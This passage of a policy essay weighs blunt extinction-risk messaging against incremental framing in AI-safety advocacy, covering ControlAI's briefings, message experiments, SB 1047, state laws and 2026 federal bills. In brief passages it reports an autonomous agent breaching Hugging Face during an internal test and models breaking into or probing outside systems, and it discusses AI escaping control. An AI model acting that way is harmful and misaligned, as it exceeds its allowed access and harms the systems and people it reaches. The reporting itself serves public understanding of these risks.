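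Some of this rise may come from how signatures were counted, since lawmakers from the first group could have signed months after their briefing. ControlAI also had time to practise its pitch, and García Martínez advises keeping about 80% of a pitch fixed and experimenting with the rest. By early 2026, a politician who had hesitated in 2025 could see more than a hundred colleagues on the list, which should have made signing feel safer if the common-knowledge theory is right. More capable AI and more alarming news could also have made politicians more willing to sign.

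In Canada, the supporters listed on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, number about a quarter of the lawmakers it has briefed there, if the two undated counts cover the same period. A lower rate than in Britain need not mean that Canadians are less receptive, because ControlAI calls for a stronger measure in its Canadian statement, an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence, than in its British one, which calls for binding regulation.

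The American figures are harder to interpret. According to lgonza, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices by spring 2026. So most of its contacts were with staffers, who cannot sign a statement on their employers' behalf.

### What a signature is worth

All the British figures come from ControlAI or sources close to it. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, and lgonza's assessment discloses that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The supporters' names are public, so outsiders can check them, but they can't check how many meetings led to nothing.

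Wasil and García Martínez both warn that people in politics will not tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. Politeness is less of a problem for their accounts because both looked for actions. Wasil noted who introduced him to colleagues or sent him drafts, and García Martínez counted public support.

Lawmakers who accept a briefing are not typical, since those who find the subject ridiculous can ignore an emailed invitation. The campaign's supporters make up about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, lgonza estimates. That share is a better measure of the campaign's reach than the half it won among those it met.

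Signing also doesn't commit a politician to much. The British statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. The only danger signatories themselves assert is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the government to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI. A backbencher loyal to the government could sign the statement without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

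ControlAI's messaging is therefore only partly blunt. It speaks openly of extinction in the briefing, then offers politicians a national-security reason to act. Its *2025 Impact report* describes its British supporters as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI's results are strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes politicians refuse to be associated with a campaign. But because it used both arguments, the results don't show whether an advocate should use the extinction argument, the security argument or both.

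lgonza compares the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, a British climate campaign, has gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year since 2020, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI gained 125 parliamentarians in 16 months with around three people briefing them, on an issue that was new to most. This is impressive for such a small team. But the campaigns differed in their causes, their requests and the political mood, so the comparison says more about ControlAI's efficiency than about its framing.

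Some British politicians have since accepted a much harder request. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister in September 2026 to support a ban on building superintelligence. They too called it a "national and international security threat". The government refused, so a respectable backbencher could now support a ban, but ministers would not act on it. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar demand on the left in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants candidates to start talking about it.

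LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, connects growing concern in Congress about companies losing control of their models to recent cyber incidents, so advocates cannot take all the credit for that concern. Earlier briefings may have helped politicians understand the incidents, but the incidents might have concerned them anyway.

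### What tests on the public have found

Experiments can isolate the effect of framing, though most of the available ones involve members of the public rather than policymakers. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

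The jobs framing ranked first, and the framing about children also did very well. The weapons framing had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is the best evidence that public campaigns should start with familiar harms. But the method only ranks messages against each other. Participants had to pick a least compelling message even if all four alarmed them, so a theme could rank last and still persuade many people. Focus groups also suggested a weakness in the winning theme. People who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the fear with politics.

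Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that shifted opinion and policy with a message about mass death. They reply that people already knew about Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. If that explains the difference, extinction messages might become more effective as people see AI systems escape control in smaller ways.

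Polls conflict on whether public concern has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, citing a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the fall presumably comes from a comparison with an older poll, and differences in question wording could explain much of it. Neither figure is good evidence that years of extinction warnings have put the public off.

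People may also react differently to a long explanation than to a single line. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. A briefing for a poorly informed lawmaker is more like this event than like a slogan. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, and the study had no control group.

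### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If blunt messaging does widen the range of policies that policymakers will consider, it might also distract them from nearer-term risks. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, made this objection: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." In 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and the Lords have since held two debates on superintelligence and extinction.

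In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls extinction talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds it suspicious that tech CEOs renewed their warnings just as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Each group read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were,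 or how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

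This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job loss. It is weaker evidence against Lennard, because participants could rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't establish what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

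Critics have not shown that such a diversion happens either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that extinction talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and points out that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. The April roundtable was only one meeting, but it does show legislators raising deepfakes and data leaks along with their larger fears.

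### From the public to legislators

Legislators differ from survey participants in ways that favour both blunt messaging and palatable framings. They can spend 45 minutes with an expert and ask questions, which should help an unfamiliar argument. But they also have to defend their positions to voters, which favours appeals to worries that voters already have. Public reactions matter to them mainly when constituents voice them, and even then the effect may be small. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these directly produced only 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures.

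In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wished (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Polls on AI may therefore influence politicians who see them, but the experiment did not compare different ways of describing a danger.

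Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages on officials. ControlAI could do so fairly easily, since it says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. It could choose at random whether each briefing opens with extinction or with national security, make the same request at the end, and count how many lawmakers agree. With 100 lawmakers in each group, a difference between 50% and 35% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. To be honest with lawmakers, the briefers would still have to mention extinction in the security version, so the trial would test only which topic to raise first.

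## What legislation has followed each approach

MIRI's case for blunt messaging depends on its views on which laws would work and how legislatures come to pass them. MIRI believes that only a drastic law, such as an enforced worldwide halt, would prevent extinction. Incrementalists can reply that smaller laws reduce the risk and give governments the staff and information they would need to enforce a halt later. This reply is weak if MIRI is right about the technology, because a company could comply with every reporting rule and still build a superintelligence. It is stronger if problems develop in stages and reporting rules reveal the early ones.

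MIRI also believes that legislators will pass a drastic law only if they grasp the danger. But Leicht's description of the coalition to slow AI down suggests that its members have many different motives. A frightening incident can also persuade a legislator who has never met an advocate.

Finally, MIRI believes that diluting the message weakens the resulting law. A bill from December 2024 supports this. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress openly for strong safety laws, writes that Senator Mitt Romney and his co-sponsors addressed only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and made no provision for AI whose goals conflict with human values. This seems to be the bill that Carson praised for naming "existential risks", so even naming the risk doesn't guarantee that a bill will cover the version MIRI fears. Incrementalists can answer that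 legislatures widen laws later, and that some modest bills already cover loss of control. For instance, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for that risk.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drastic law would remove all of the extinction risk but has a 2% chance of passing. Campaigning for it removes 2% of the risk on average. A modest law with a 30% chance of passing does equally well if it would remove about 7% of the risk (0.30 × 0.07 ≈ 0.02). The disagreement is over how much risk the modest law would remove. It is the better choice if it would remove 10%, but much worse if it would remove only 1%.

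Two advocates who put the chance of extinction at 10% and 90% should choose the same law if they agree on the other numbers, because the size of the risk cancels out of this comparison. That may not hold once they count the downsides of a halt, which are harder to justify when the risk is small.

Advocates can also pursue both laws. If the modest law would reduce the risk by 3%, or 0.9% on average given that it might not pass, pursuing it alongside the drastic law raises the total average reduction to about 2.9%, provided the drastic law's chances stay the same. But legislators who pass the modest law might feel that they have dealt with AI, which is roughly what Soares worries about. If that lowered the drastic law's chance to 1%, the total would be about 1.9%, slightly worse than campaigning for the drastic law alone.

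Green-Lowe's group held 406 congressional meetings in under two years and got its edits into three bills. None of the three passed, though he points out that almost nothing else passed in that Congress either.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the most disputed test of these ideas. Soares thinks the bill failed partly because it did not openly state the reason for it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he reports that a friend who helped draft it thinks it was "just slightly too controversial".

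The bill would have required more than the annual safety reports Soares describes. Formally called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, it would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. It would also have made them liable in some circumstances. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft, describes the same purpose. The sponsors therefore spoke openly about catastrophic risks, though they did not lead with extinction.

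Governor Gavin Newsom understood that the bill was meant to address catastrophic risk, since the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (29 September 2024) begins by describing safeguards meant "to prevent catastrophic harm". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he objected to the bill covering only large, expensive models, whatever people used them for, and feared it would give the public a "false sense of security". Nothing in these statements suggests that he suspected a hidden motive, which counts against Soares's explanation of the veto.

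Newsom's stated objections don't fit the drafter's explanation well either, because lighter duties would not have changed which models the bill covered. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the computing power used to train them and requires much less of their developers. So the weight of the duties and the industry's opposition to them probably mattered more than he admitted. The legislature had passed the Act by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, so the drafters needed only Newsom's signature. They were probably right that he would have signed a weaker bill, although SB 53 is more than slightly weaker.

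Soares may not disagree about SB 1047's chances. He wanted a different bill, built around the extinction threat. He recalls thinking at the time that it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he says this memory could be hindsight. A critic asked him who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 surely would not have. Soares's best answer is about later bills. He thinks politicians learned from SB 1047 that annual reports were a sufficient response to AI and that serious people didn't mention extinction.

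### The state laws that passed

Three states have since enacted modest laws aimed at preventing catastrophe. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties on large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
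| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, from 2028 |

SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk, so its sponsors wrote one of the blunt advocates' central worries into law without asking legislators to believe that AI could cause extinction. The laws have also become stricter in roughly the order Leicht recommends, from transparency towards outside assessment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed two more bills that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, under which California will certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors.

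MIRI could still say that none of these duties would stop a company from training a superintelligence. The laws are also easy to undo. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, originally barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which all three laws cover.

### The charge that security talk feeds a race

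Advocates who warn about China may convince politicians that America must build superintelligence first. Soares quotes two politicians in his account of SB 1047, but only Ted Cruz's remark is about competition with China. JD Vance's remark is about established companies keeping out rivals, so a less China-centred message would not have addressed it.

An interviewer later asked Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies race towards superintelligence, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought Vance was intent on a suicidal race. Both readings are fair, because Vance took loss of control seriously but doubted that America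 could safely pause. An advocate who had convinced him of the danger would still have needed to explain how to make China stop too.

President Trump used the race framing at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Safety advocates are hard to blame for this framing, since politicians worried about China long before anyone briefed them on AI. A more plausible criticism is that advocates who rely on the rivalry with China reinforce it and leave themselves no good reply when a staffer proposes winning the race.

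But a national-security framing doesn't have to name a rival. The British politicians who asked for a ban called superintelligence itself the threat. In Washington, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards. Advocates can likewise talk about security while asking both the United States and China to slow down.

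### From Coxon's warning to the White House accord

The kill-switch bill that members of Congress cited in September 2026 predated the warnings. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites "catastrophic harm" as the reason for the bill.

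The bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. For the same reason, the bill might not cover an AI that escaped during development, as many extinction scenarios assume. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when.

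Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a post accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". He had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, also saw a meaningful risk, but a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning.

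Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within days. Their proposals ranged from a select committee to a special session, and Solender described them as still "concepts of a plan". Cruz, who had portrayed regulation as helping China, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

Speaker Mike Johnson called the fear of extinction overstated, said the companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal close to a vote. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes the window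 for acting before the elections as "essentially shut" by 16 September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Meanwhile, a backlash had begun. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts on X into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, a "doomer cult", and another linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, though some had no known ties to either. The attackers had used these arguments before, so Coxon's warning probably gave an existing campaign an opportunity to spread.

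On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most drastic proposal, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban would cover any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, and that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A helpful flank effect would look like this, with a moderate group setting itself apart from a radical proposal, but there is no sign that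 the contrast won the group any votes.

Three weeks of extinction warnings led to a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams and independent auditors, and an independent committee is to review the auditors' findings. These commitments are not legally binding, and an incrementalist might have proposed similar ones.

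### The federal bills in December

In the weeks after the elections gave the Democrats control of the House from January 2027, lawmakers put forward more detailed bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the main federal bills had become law by early December.

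| Bill | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders by Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Unveiled in September, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification, no binding safety standards | Trahan has outlined a revision that would spare stronger state laws |
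| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | Newly introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what blunt advocates fear. It would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so they could in effect ban AI from improving itself without people. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A year or two earlier, bills of this kind dealt with misuse or reporting, so Congress has moved, at least in draft bills, towards addressing the danger that MIRI describes.

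Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, wants to pass the kill-switch bill before this Congress ends. Bills not passed by January lapse, and their sponsors must start again. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that sponsors would also face a president who wants light regulation.

### The British bill and amendment

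In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, NC12, to the British government's cyber security bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also require them to report on the possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. According to lgonza, the Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

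Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a separate British bill would go further and ban superintelligence. The government has refused to support a ban, and bills without government support rarely pass in Britain. ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, who can propose such measures but cannot schedule parliamentary time for them. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

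### Advocacy, events and insiders

Coxon's resignation did not prompt the kill-switch bill or the proposals to ban superintelligence. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill almost seven weeks before he resigned, and Perrigo was already reporting on the proposals the day he did. The breach at Hugging Face prompted the kill-switch bill, but Lieu was already convinced of the risk. By lgonza's account, when ControlAI began its campaign in late 2024, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Blunt messaging may have helped make him ready to sponsor a bill when an incident came, even though he then promoted it in milder terms.

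Coxon's warning greatly increased attention to AI. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year. MIRI had said much the same thing for years without such a jump, so the speaker probably mattered more than the bluntness. Coxon was a well-placed employee who had given up money to speak, and his colleagues agreed with him. But in the same month Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the reaction in Congress.

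Many of these events depended on better AI, because weaker models could not have broken into anything. In the 2025 forum discussion, one of Soares's critics argued that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that staffers had been receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and that somebody had to show members of Congress what the new models could do. His reply is reasonable, but by its logic, anyone who explained the evidence well deserves credit, including advocates who never mentioned extinction.

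Each camp's strongest claim to credit is for a measure that predates the events of summer 2026. Advocates of blunt messaging can cite NC12, which ControlAI helped write and its signatories co-sponsored. Incrementalists can cite SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and companies already have to obey.
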